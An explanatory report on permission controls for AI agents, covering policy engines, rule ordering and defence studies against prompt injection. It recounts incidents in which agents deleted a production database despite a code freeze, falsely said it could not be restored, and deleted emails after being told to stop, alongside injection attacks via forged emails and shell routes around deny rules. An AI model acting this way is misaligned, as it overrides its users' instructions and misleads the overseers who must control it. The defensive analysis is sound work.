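# Governing what AI agents do: permissions for actions, sequences of actions and memory

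## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean to give it permission?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop. The tools are ordinary software functions that might, for example, read an email or pay a supplier. A person states the goal in plain language, and the model chooses which tools to call, in what order and how many times. Coding agents, which read and write files and run commands, are the best-known kind. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) dates their widespread use to early 2025 and cites an estimate that annualised spending on AI coding applications reached $34 billion by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025. Organisations also use agents to answer customers and prepare financial reports.

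Giving an agent permission means deciding which actions it may take on its own, which need someone's agreement first, and which it may never take. Organisations have made such decisions about employees and programs for decades, mostly by assigning rights to accounts. This works poorly for agents because nobody writes down their steps beforehand, and because they can make payments, send messages, and delete or publish information as well as read it.

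### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents follow the same pattern.

1. A user gives the agent a task. The harness, which is the ordinary program that runs the agent, joins the task to some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The resulting text is the prompt.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model.
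3. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run one named function with particular inputs.
4. If the model has returned a tool call, the harness runs the function and adds the result to the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which chooses its next call with the result in view. The loop stops when the model returns a message instead of a call.

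One request from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin points out.

A tool call is only text until the harness acts on it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) prints an example, a single line that names a search tool and the phrase to look up. The harness runs the search and appends the result. The model receives only the text the harness supplies and can act only through the calls the harness carries out. The harness is therefore an obvious place for controls, and *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists a "verification and governance layer" among the harness's six components.

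The harness can miss an action if one of the tools runs arbitrary code. The agent can then write a small program that sends email directly, and the harness receives only a request to run code. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) raises this case but adds that, as of March 2026, most agents in companies could not use code this freely.

A model's context is the text it receives at each step. It contains the task, the instructions and the earlier calls and results from the same session, up to a maximum length. When a Codex session grows too long, the harness replaces the record with a shorter one. Each new session starts with a fresh context. Persistent memory is information that the agent stores in one session and uses in later ones, such as a note about where a supplier wants its payment confirmations sent.

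In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or a support ticket, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. This works because that content enters the same context as the user's request, and the model does not reliably distinguish between the two.

### An invoice agent at work

An agent in a company's accounts department might be able to read an inbox, list invoices, change a supplier's bank details, make payments, send email and keep notes. On a Friday, a clerk types, "Pay the Harlow Paper invoice that is due this week." An ordinary run might go as follows.

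1. List invoices. Input: Harlow Paper, due this week. Result: one invoice, number 4471, for $1,840.
2. Read inbox. Input: messages from Harlow Paper. Result: one message with invoice 4471 attached, for the same amount.
3. Read notes. Input: Harlow Paper. Result: "Send payment confirmations to their accounts office, not to the sales contact."
4. Pay. Input: invoice 4471, $1,840, to the bank account on file. Result: payment accepted.
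5. Send email. Input: a confirmation, addressed to Harlow Paper's accounts office. Result: sent.
6. Write note. Input: "Invoice 4471 paid on Friday." Result: stored.

This ordered record of actions, inputs and results is the agent's path. Steps 4 and 5 are consequential steps, meaning that they are hard to undo, costly, or have effects outside the organisation. The clerk did not specify the order. Given the same request on another day, the agent might open the inbox first, or skip the notes and send the confirmation to the wrong person. Kaptein and colleagues report seeing paths that range from a handful of steps to thousands, and treat this variability as part of what makes agents useful. It also means that there is no single behaviour to check before the agent starts work.

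### Accounts, roles and allowlists

Access control in most organisations starts from accounts. A person or a program logs in, and the system looks up what that account may do. Setting rights one account at a time soon becomes laborious. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formally described an alternative that some banks and software makers already used, which is to attach the rights to a job. A bank defines the role of teller, lists the transactions that a teller may run, and assigns people to the role. A person can run a transaction only while acting in an assigned role that includes it. When the person changes jobs, the administrator changes the assignment without having to change the list.

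NIST's *least privilege* glossary entry defines the term as restricting users, and the processes acting for them, to the minimum access their tasks require. A related idea is the allowlist, which names what may run and blocks everything else. NIST's *application allowlisting* entry applies this to the programs on a computer. An agent's allowlist names the tools it may use, regardless of what it has done before.

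This older tradition dealt with actions as well as data. Ferraiolo and Kuhn wanted to control "who can perform what acts on what information", and they gave a banking example to show why. A teller who enters a deposit and a supervisor who corrects one need exactly the same access to the same files, so distinguishing between them requires a rule about transactions rather than files. They also discussed separation of duties, the principle that one person should not both initiate and authorise a payment. A flexible form of the principle lets someone hold both roles but stops them from authorising a payment they initiated. Applying this form requires the system to take account of what the person did earlier.

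So the aims carry over to agents fairly well, but one assumption behind them does not. The 1992 scheme defines a transaction as a program together with the data it touches, and assumes that a designer binds the two before anyone uses them. Ferraiolo and Kuhn advised certifying these programs and then trusting them, and observed that a role's transactions change slowly once an organisation has set them up. A reviewer could therefore read the deposit program, check that it did one sensible thing, and then worry only about who could run it.

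The invoice agent has no such program for an administrator to read. An administrator who grants it the tools for paying and for changing bank details permits the model to use them in any order and with any input. Least privilege is hard to apply for the same reason. *Minimum Cyber Security Standards* (2025), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), ties the principle to the permissions needed for "pre-approved functions", a definition that suits conventional software. Most runs of the invoice agent don't require changing a supplier's bank details, but the agent needs that tool when a supplier moves banks. If the company leaves the tool in place, the agent could redirect money during any routine payment run.

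NIST treats least privilege for AI agents as an open question. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish it for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

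### What a permission can cover besides data

The smallest unit of permission is a single action, which is one tool call with its inputs. The invoice agent might have permission to pay, but only up to $5,000 and only to suppliers already on file. The tool's name is therefore not enough to tell whether a payment is allowed. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, introduces a test set in which every violation uses a tool that the policy permits. In a typical case, the agent uses a permitted transfer tool to send an amount above the limit.

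A permission can also cover a sequence of actions. Updating a supplier's bank details and paying an invoice are both routine office work. But updating the details because an email asked for it, then paying a large invoice into the new account ten minutes later, is how a common invoice fraud works. Kaptein and colleagues make the same point with a database read followed by an email to an outside address. Each step looks harmless alone, but together they suggest that someone is taking data out of the company.

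The organisation decides what the agent may store in memory, from which sources, and which later tasks may use it. Suppose the invoice agent reads a forged email and saves the note "Harlow Paper has moved to a new bank". The agent may use the note in next month's run without opening the email again, so a check that covers only the current session's messages will find nothing suspicious.

The fourth object of permission is continued conformity to approved behaviour. An organisation approves an agent based on how a particular model behaved with particular instructions and tools, and any of these can change afterwards. Kaptein and colleagues propose that the organisation compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the agent's definition when it registers the agent, and compute it again before each task. A mismatch means that someone, or the agent itself, has altered the definition since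 approval. The check takes little computation and detects any change to the definition, but an agent with an unchanged definition can still act differently as its notes accumulate or as it receives different kinds of email.

Even a careful set of permissions can allow actions that the user did not want. If the clerk asks for a list of overdue invoices and the agent pays them, it may have broken no rule. This is overreach, an action that the agent is technically able to take but that the task did not authorise. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer agents' requests for permission. They recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended.

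### Instructions and enforcement

To stop its invoice agent from changing bank details unasked, a company can write "never change bank details without confirmation" into the prompt, or it can place a check outside the model that blocks the call. Software outside the model that checks each proposed action against rules is called a policy engine. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the prompt makes some courses of action less likely, while the outside check removes them. In its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic likewise says that the harness enforces permission rules and that instructions in the prompt only shape what the model attempts.

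Products often combine instructions with enforcement, and telling them apart takes some care. Codex inserts a message into the prompt that describes its sandbox and explains when to ask the user for permission. That message is an instruction, while the sandbox, a confined environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach, is enforcement. Bolin notes that the sandbox confines only Codex's own command tool, and that tools connected from elsewhere must supply their own safeguards. Approval gates, the points at which an agent must stop until a person or a reviewing model agrees, can also be either. A gate is enforcement if the harness stops the agent, but only an instruction if the prompt asks the agent to check first, because that relies on the agent to comply.

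Instructions do have a large effect. Shang and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to lead it into breaking a policy. When the agent had not seen the policy, it made a violating call more than 98% of the time. With the policy in its prompt, it did so 13% to 15% of the time. The agent also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. Because the requests were deliberate provocations, the violation rates do not predict how often an agent would break policy in ordinary office work. For payments, though, deliberate provocation is the case that matters, and roughly one attempt in seven succeeded even when the agent had the policy.

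*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a small example of the difference between an attempt and its effect. The study gave a model the same prompt, which asked for a transfer that policy prohibited, under three conditions. Without tools, the model refused. With tools and no hard limit, it made two transfers of $1,000 each, breaking the policy. When the environment enforced the limit, the model tried to send $2,000 at once and the environment blocked the transfer. The study's tests of this kind included Llama 3.1, which is now old, and a single example proves little about how often models behave this way. But it does show why a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what the same model will do when it has tools, and why a block is useful even when the model attempts the action.

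Enforcement stops only what the rule describes. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a rule blocks commands beginning with "git push", which publishes code, but allows the same command with an extra option between "git" and "push". Some violations also depend on facts missing from the agent's context. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, unaware that one file in it is only for human resources staff and managers. Neither the file's name nor the tool's results show this restriction. Five models were tested on 60 risky cases of this general type, and each went ahead with between 54 and 59 of them. Wu and Gong also built a checker outside the model and gave it the company's records of who may see what. Its decisions were right 93% of the time, compared with 69% for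 a filter that looked only at content.

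## Why is controlling access to data not enough?

Suppose the company has carefully limited the invoice agent's data access. The agent can read invoices, its inbox and its own notes, all of which it needs for its work, but not payroll or customer files. It then receives an email that appears to come from Harlow Paper and gives new bank details. The agent changes the supplier's record and pays $1,840 into a stranger's account. The company loses the money even though the agent read only records it was allowed to read and no confidential information left the company.

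Organisations care about the effects of an agent's actions, such as how much it spends and whom it sends information to. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, argue that permissions should describe those effects, because permission to use a mail service does not specify which mail the agent may send. In their example, a user wants the agent to send one summary to Alice. The system turns this into a credential for sending mail, and the mail service then checks only that the credential is valid. The agent could therefore send the summary to Bob and still pass every check. Wei and Xiong propose a formal model for carrying the original restriction through to the last check, though they have not yet measured it in operation.

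Reading data is usually only the first step of an agent's task, so a rule about reading doesn't cover most of the task. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it, and that the two must be decided separately.

### Harm that a data rule does not cover

An agent can cause harm with a valid credential. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may issue refunds up to a set amount. The system can confirm that a refund is under the limit, but not whether a manager should approve it or whether the customer has consented. Similarly, the invoice agent has no confirmation that the new account belongs to Harlow Paper. *AIRGuard* (2026) calls it "authority confusion" when an agent treats content that an attacker could have influenced as sufficient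 reason to act. A well-formed email address or account number can appear in a document that the agent was right to read, but that does not give the agent permission to send email or money to it.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites a broadly similar real attack on Azure's MCP Server, which connects agents to cloud tools. The attacker used a valid credential to exploit a software flaw, and no policy governed what the server then did. A patch would have fixed that flaw, but it would not help with the invoice agent, whose tools for changing bank details and making payments both worked as intended.

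Harm can also come from the order of steps. *Bounded Agents* (2026) observes that classical access control judges each request in isolation, so it misses this kind of harm. The invoice agent could safely have changed the bank details and then paid if a clerk had phoned Harlow Paper in between. A rule that catches the fraud therefore has to take earlier steps into account. Limits on individual agents have a similar weakness, since Wei and Xiong note that two agents each allowed one purchase will make two in total.

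An agent's stored notes can change what it does later. A note of the forged bank details would outlast the email, and a data rule would not stop the agent from using it, because the agent is allowed to read its own notes. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may inform a decision from information with the authority to approve one. Telling them apart requires provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from. Without it, a note that came from a forger looks the same as one that came from the clerk.

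Finally, an agent's behaviour can change after approval while the list of records it may read stays the same. *Artificial Id* (2026) therefore argues that authorisation cannot rest only on behaviour observed during training.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. After nine days the agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

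Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. According to SaaStr, he had repeated the instruction many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), which draws on his posts, describes how he tried again to impose a freeze after the deletion and concluded that Replit offered no way to enforce one. He reported that the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

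The agent had valid permission to write to the production database because Replit then used a single database for both testing and live data. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to the agent. The system needed a rule, enforced outside the model, that blocked destructive changes to live data, at least during a freeze.

Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, admitted to "panicking" after its queries came back empty. This explanation deserves little weight, because the agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, and he then restored it.

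Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. Replit's current documentation states that the agent cannot modify the production database but can read it through a read-only copy, so for most apps the agent can still see live data. The agent can also still affect the production database indirectly, because when a user publishes an app, Replit applies the structural changes that the user and the agent made in development, such as removing a column, to the production database. Replit flags changes that could destroy data and waits for the user to approve them.

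### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence effort (Fortune, 2026). In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. The agent started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots, which show her telling the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

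Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens a long session record, and that this removed her instruction. The screenshots do not show whether this happened, but compaction is known to lose instructions and is a plausible cause here.

OpenClaw had valid permission to delete mail from Yue's account, but the harness had no approval gate. A gate would have blocked every deletion until she agreed, whatever the model's context contained. A stop command that worked from her phone would also have limited the damage.

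The case also shows that approval can go out of date. The workflow had succeeded on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, and Yue had come to trust it. Those weeks were good evidence that it worked on a small inbox, where the session presumably never grew long enough for compaction to matter.

Neither agent had to break a security control. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls this an authority failure and applies the term to a UK AI Security Institute test in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

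### A study of 290 reports

Two well-known incidents could be flukes. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026) looked for a pattern in 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, where developers post bugs, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand and had an AI agent label all 290, then reviewed its output and refined their definitions.

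Confirmed harm was described in 158 reports, and demonstrated attacks in another 49. Among these 207, the agent overwrote files in 44%, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

The remaining 83 reports described flaws without demonstrated harm, but Zhong and colleagues included them when they counted causes. One report can have several causes, so the figures overlap.

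| Where the failure lay | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model (168 reports) | Took an action that did not match the user's intent | 130 |
| | Did not follow an explicit instruction | 56 |
| | Followed instructions planted by an attacker | 21 |
| Harness (218 reports) | A guardrail failed | 147 |
| | A fixed policy was too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| User (105 reports) | Had set the agent to run without asking | 80 |
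| | Approved a request that did not show its effects | 31 |

Attackers account for a small part of this. Far more often, the model misjudged an ordinary request. One agent deleted files that its user had asked it to archive, and another, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code. In 28 reports, an instruction dropped out of the agent's context during a long session, which Yue believes happened in her case.

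A rule that restricts access to data works only if it covers every way the agent can reach the data. Many harnesses give the agent both a dedicated tool for reading files and a shell, which runs arbitrary commands. In 77 reports of harness failures, the rules on the dedicated tools did not apply to the shell. If the harness refused to open a file through the reading tool, the agent could still print it with a short shell command.

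These figures do not show how often agents misuse files, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without a report. They probably understate leaks, since users notice a wiped disk sooner than a stolen password. The 83 reports of flaws may inflate the harness's share, because people tend to file such reports about products. Even so, overwriting and deletion make up so much of the recorded harm that a policy that covers only disclosure would miss most of it.

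### The case for controlling data first

Some security companies and commentators would start by restricting access to data. An agent cannot leak a file that it cannot open, whatever path it takes and whatever instructions an attacker hides in its inbox. Restricting access therefore works without anyone having to predict the agent's behaviour, which is the hard part of writing rules about actions. Leaks are unusually hard to undo, since a deleted file can be restored from a backup but a leaked password can't be made secret again. Someone also has to write rules on actions for each tool, keep them current and answer the agent's requests for approval.

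Erik du Toit of the software company OpenText says that organisations are connecting data to systems that can act on it before confirming that the data is safe to use (Burrows, 2026, *Data governance at the speed of AI*). The Cloud Security Alliance considers system-level permissions too coarse for agents that handle sensitive information, and recommends enforcing least privilege at the data layer. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. On that view, an organisation that cleans up its old access rights has already done much of what it needs to do to govern agents.

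This argument is right about leaks. *Before the Tool Call* cites a 14-day exercise in which agents revealed social security numbers after someone changed one verb in a request. If the agents had not had the numbers, no wording could have made them reveal them. Confining coding agents to the project folder would also have helped in many of the cases that Zhong and colleagues studied, since 42% involved harm to files outside it. But the agents often had a legitimate reason to leave the folder, for example to read a user's configuration files, and most of the harm occurred inside the project.

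The Replit case also partly supports the data-first position. SaaStr says that separate databases would have prevented the deletion, and separating them is a data control. But the separation worked by stopping the agent from changing live data, which Replit still lets it read. If "data control" includes who may change or delete a record, then it already covers some actions, and much of the disagreement is about what the term means. In its version of the position, the Cloud Security Alliance goes some way towards this broader definition by asking organisations to assess what an agent writes and how much authority it has to act.

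Kiteworks' *An Alignment Researcher Could Not Stop Her Own AI Agent* uses the incident with Yue's inbox to argue for governing the data that agents access. Kiteworks sells data controls, but the problem with the argument is that the example does not fit it. The agent had to read the inbox to suggest what to delete, and Yue's complaint was that it deleted her mail, not that it disclosed any. Read-only access would have saved the emails, but that is a limit on what the agent may do with data it can already see. Yue would also have had to lift that limit to let the agent carry out any suggestion she approved.

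Limiting what the agent could read would not have stopped the invoice fraud either, because the agent cannot pay suppliers without seeing their invoices, messages and bank details. A rule on payments could require the company to confirm new bank details through a contact it already has on file. *AC4A* (2026), which presents an access-control system for agents, acknowledges that action rules also have limits. Such a system can stop an agent from buying a flight when the user only asked it to find one, but it cannot ensure that a permitted purchase is the correct one.

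Good evidence supports the objection that controls on actions burden users. One user in the file study switched off delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Frequent requests also lead to approval fatigue, in which people agree without looking. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action. But limits on data access cause problems too. In 41 reports, sandboxes that restricted file access either blocked legitimate work, such as running tests, or left the files inside them unprotected.

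How often an action rule interrupts the user also depends on what it checks. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, shows the agent which files each command has altered, and asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. They tested it with Claude Code on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, but the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code interrupted the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about equally often. The test program approved every request automatically, so these figures don't show whether people would have made good decisions. YoloFS can hold changes back because they take place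 on the user's own machine. It can't hold back an email or a payment, so those have to be checked before the agent acts.

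## How do rules on single actions work?

Before the harness runs a proposed tool call, it passes the call to a policy engine, which checks the call against the organisation's rules. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes a design in which the engine receives the caller's identity and role, the tool, its arguments, the target and a few counts of recent calls. Arguments are the inputs the agent has filled in, such as a payee and an amount.

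The engine usually returns one of three decisions. If it allows the call, the harness runs it. If it denies the call, the harness blocks it and tells the agent. If the decision is to ask, the harness waits for a person or a reviewing model to answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the option to ask distinguishes control over actions from older access control, because an action can be lawful and still consequential enough to need a person's judgement. Some engines can also require changes to a call. For example, the one in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* can require an access key to be removed from the arguments before the call goes out.

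### Which rule wins

Several rules may match the same call and conflict. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that resolves such conflicts by checking its rules in a fixed order and stopping at the first one that produces a decision.

1. Fixed prohibitions. Agentao denies any call that it treats as unsafe in all circumstances.
2. Read-only mode. If the session is read-only, Agentao denies every tool that can change something.
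3. Limits on this run. These are denials that apply only to the current task.
4. Rules from the user or the host, which is the application that Agentao runs inside. The first matching rule decides whether to allow, ask or deny.
5. Rules of the current mode. The mode for working on a project, for example, allows controlled file edits, asks before broad shell commands and denies destructive ones.
6. The tool's default. If nothing has matched, Agentao asks when the tool's settings require confirmation, and otherwise allows the call.

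The first three layers can only deny, so a broad "allow" from a user cannot override them. The later layers are less strict. If a host rule allows the payment tool, Agentao stops there, without checking whether the tool itself requires confirmation. A registered tool that no rule covers runs unless its settings require confirmation.

Other products order their rules differently. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, however specific each one is. In Anthropic's example, a rule that denies every command for Amazon's cloud service overrides a narrower rule that allows one harmless listing command. Under the scheme in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a call needs at least one rule that permits it and none that forbids it, so the engine blocks any tool that the administrator forgot to permit. That default is safer for an agent that can make payments, although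 some legitimate tasks will stall until someone writes the missing rule. Jin and colleagues illustrated Agentao with three case studies but did not measure how often its decisions are right.

### Three rules for the invoice agent

A company could start with these rules for its invoice agent.

| Rule | Tool | Condition on the arguments | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay | The account is not on file for the named supplier | Deny |
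| 2 | Pay | The account is on file for the named supplier, and the amount is at most $5,000 | Allow |
| 3 | Change bank details | None | Ask |

The $1,840 payment to Harlow Paper matches rule 2 and goes through. If a forged email leads the agent to pay a stranger's account directly, rule 1 blocks the payment. A payment of $8,000 to Harlow Paper's usual account matches neither payment rule, so in Agentao the tool's default would apply, and the company should set that default to ask. An allowlist that named only the payment tool would let all three payments through.

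Limits like these are already available in commercial products. AWS's documentation gives an example rule that lets only a user called John process refunds, up to a set amount. The text describes the limit as "$500 or less", but the rule requires an amount below $500. The engine enforces the rule as written, whatever its author meant, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

A limit on an argument works only if the argument controls what happens. The amount in a payment call is the amount that leaves the account, so a cap on it limits the loss from that call. Jin and colleagues describe a weaker rule, which lets a customer-support agent send a reply if the call's "confidence" argument is at least 0.9. The model fills in that argument, so it can get its reply approved by writing a high enough number.

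Missing arguments are also a problem. In Claude Code, a rule that tests a parameter does not match a call that omits it. Anthropic lets only deny and ask rules test parameters this way, reasoning that one acceptable value does not show that the whole call is safe. Rule 2 therefore checks the account and the amount together.

### Permissions that fit the task

The three rules apply whatever the clerk has asked for. If the clerk asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent is still allowed to pay any supplier on file up to $5,000. It should be allowed to send money when the clerk asks for a refund, but not when the clerk asks for a summary. The payment call looks the same in both cases, so the policy engine has to compare it with the clerk's request to tell them apart.

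*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. While looking up the transaction, the agent reads a note planted by an attacker, Eve, containing an instruction to send the $1,500 to her instead. That payment would use the same tool and amount as the refund. MetaPermit checks separately whether the tool serves the user's goal and whether the user's request justifies the arguments passed to the tool. If the user had asked for an inbox summary, a payment would fail the first test. For Alice's refund, the payment tool passes the first test, but Eve's account fails the second. MetaPermit gives the agent the reason for the denial, and the agent can then pay Bob.

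A language model answers these two questions and three others from fixed lists of options, and fixed rules turn its answers into a decision. Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two collections of simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the content that tools return. With the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, attacks succeeded 26% of the time without a defence and never with MetaPermit. With MetaPermit, the agent also completed fewer of its users' tasks under attack, 50% instead of 62%. Most of the loss came from AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, such as shopping, where completion fell from 45% to 9%.

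Fixed rules did not make the decisions fully repeatable. In a test with a different model, Ma and colleagues submitted each of 50 calls 20 times, and MetaPermit gave the same decision every time for only 42% of the calls. Asking the model directly for a verdict was less consistent, at 32%. MetaPermit also records which answer led to each decision, so an administrator can trace a mistake.

Agents use permissions that a task doesn't need. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models requests such as "check my balance" and compared the tools they called with the smallest set that would answer the request. All seven called more than they needed, and when requests were vague they called 2.7 times as many. People who reviewed 340 of the extra calls judged 71% unwanted and 12% wanted.

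Putting an exact list of the necessary tools in the prompt removed almost all of this excess without making the models miss tools they needed. When the list included a few spare tools, the models used those too, roughly in proportion to how many there were. These lists were only instructions. An enforced list would have stopped calls to anything outside it, but a generous one would still have left room for overreach. An exact list requires someone to know in advance which tools the task needs, and organisations use agents partly to avoid planning tasks in that detail.

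A model can write the list instead. *Sapien* (2026), for example, generates a policy from each request before the agent starts work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that it can be unclear which permissions a request needs, and that a manipulated prompt may result in broader permissions than the user intended.

### ActGov

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, combine task permissions with general rules that people can review before the agent starts work. Their system has three kinds of policy:

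- Task permissions set out the minimum tools and resources for the user's request. ActGov blocks everything else.
- Hard invariants apply to every task. One denies any deletion that the user's request did not call for.
- Procedural obligations set conditions that an uncertain action must meet before it runs. One requires approval for certain arguments that the agent generated itself.

To apply these policies, ActGov needs facts about each call. Ordinary code supplies many of them, such as whether the tool deletes anything. A language model supplies the facts that depend on understanding text, choosing each answer from a fixed list. For the origin of an account number, the list includes the user's own request, a trusted document, untrusted content and "unknown". The model only supplies the label, and a fixed rule then determines whether the payment goes ahead. The rule blocks the payment if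 the model correctly labels the account number in the forged email as untrusted, but not if it labels the email as trusted.

For the main tests, GPT-5.5 drafted and revised the policies over ten rounds, and people reviewed them. A solver (a program that searches for logical counterexamples) then looked for any combination of facts under which the policies would violate a stated safety condition. Passing this check shows that the policies are consistent with those conditions, but not that the model will label a particular email correctly.

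Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested four models, each with ActGov and with no defence. Attacks succeeded between 3% and 11% of the time with no defence, depending on the model and the test collection, and at most 0.7% of the time with ActGov. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-v4-pro, including those for policies developed on one collection and applied to tasks from the other.

| Tasks | Defence | Tasks completed when not under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
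|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | None | 77% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov, policies developed on AgentDyn | 60% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov, policies developed on AgentDojo | 10% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | None | 88% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | ActGov, policies developed on AgentDojo | 76% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | ActGov, policies developed on AgentDyn | 22% | 0% |

On AgentDyn, about 24 of 280 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. ActGov reduced that to two, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 17 percentage points. That drop may be acceptable for an agent that pays invoices but not for one that only drafts text. It also varied between models. When nobody was attacking, Qwen3.6-flash completed as many AgentDyn tasks with ActGov as without it.

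On unfamiliar tasks, ActGov stayed safe mainly by blocking most of the work. Its better results may be partly due to familiar tasks, because Zhang, Peng and colleagues split the test cases by pairing of user task and attack, so the same task could appear in both development and testing. A company that adopts this approach should expect to develop the policies on its own tasks and revise them when the work changes.

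### Rules by consequence

Writing a rule for each tool becomes impractical when an agent has hundreds of tools, many with obscure names. An organisation can instead write rules about what an action does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) uses four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. The user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. A single rule on spending covers every tool that spends money, including tools the organisation adds later. If several rules match an action, the strictest applies.

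Someone or something must first work out what each tool does. Yan built a mapper that uses Claude Sonnet 5 to do this from the tool's name, description and expected inputs. To test the mapper, Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Three people labelled 120 of the tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan refined the mapper's instructions on 20 of the labelled tools and tested it on the other 100.

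The mapper's full set of action labels matched the human labels for 69% of the 100 unseen tools. It identified the main action for 90% of them, so many of its errors were in the labels for a tool's other actions. Those errors matter because a tool that mainly edits records may also be able to delete them.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The mapper let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked, and it blocked 4% of those that it should have let through. Asking the user whenever the model reported low confidence reduced the share wrongly let through only to 11%, because the model's reported confidence fell below the threshold for asking on only three of the 120 tools. Yan also ran the mapper ten times on each of ten difficult tools, and five of them received different action labels in different runs.

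The error rates would probably be lower on a typical set of tools, because Yan chose hard cases. But an organisation most needs correct labels for its high-stakes tools, and Yan concludes that the mapper is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The three human labellers agreed closely, so a company with a few dozen tools could reasonably have people label them.

Even when the labels are correct, the categories are very broad. If the company sets spending to "allow", the invoice agent can pay anyone any amount, and if it sets spending to "never", the agent cannot do its job. People in Yan's user study mostly chose "ask", which postpones the decision until the agent is about to act. Yan suggests narrower rules based on details such as the recipient or the amount. The mapper could not support such rules on its own, because it labels each tool once and does not check the arguments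 of each call.

### What a rule on one action misses

A rule about a tool restricts little if the tool can do almost anything. The shell is the clearest example, because the agent can get past a deny rule by wording a command differently, as with the "git push" rule. Anthropic points out that broad allow rules can also permit too much. The program Devbox runs whatever command follows its name, so a rule that allows "devbox run" followed by anything also allows a command that deletes files. Anthropic advises users to limit file and network access with a sandbox, because a sandbox's limits apply however the agent words a command.

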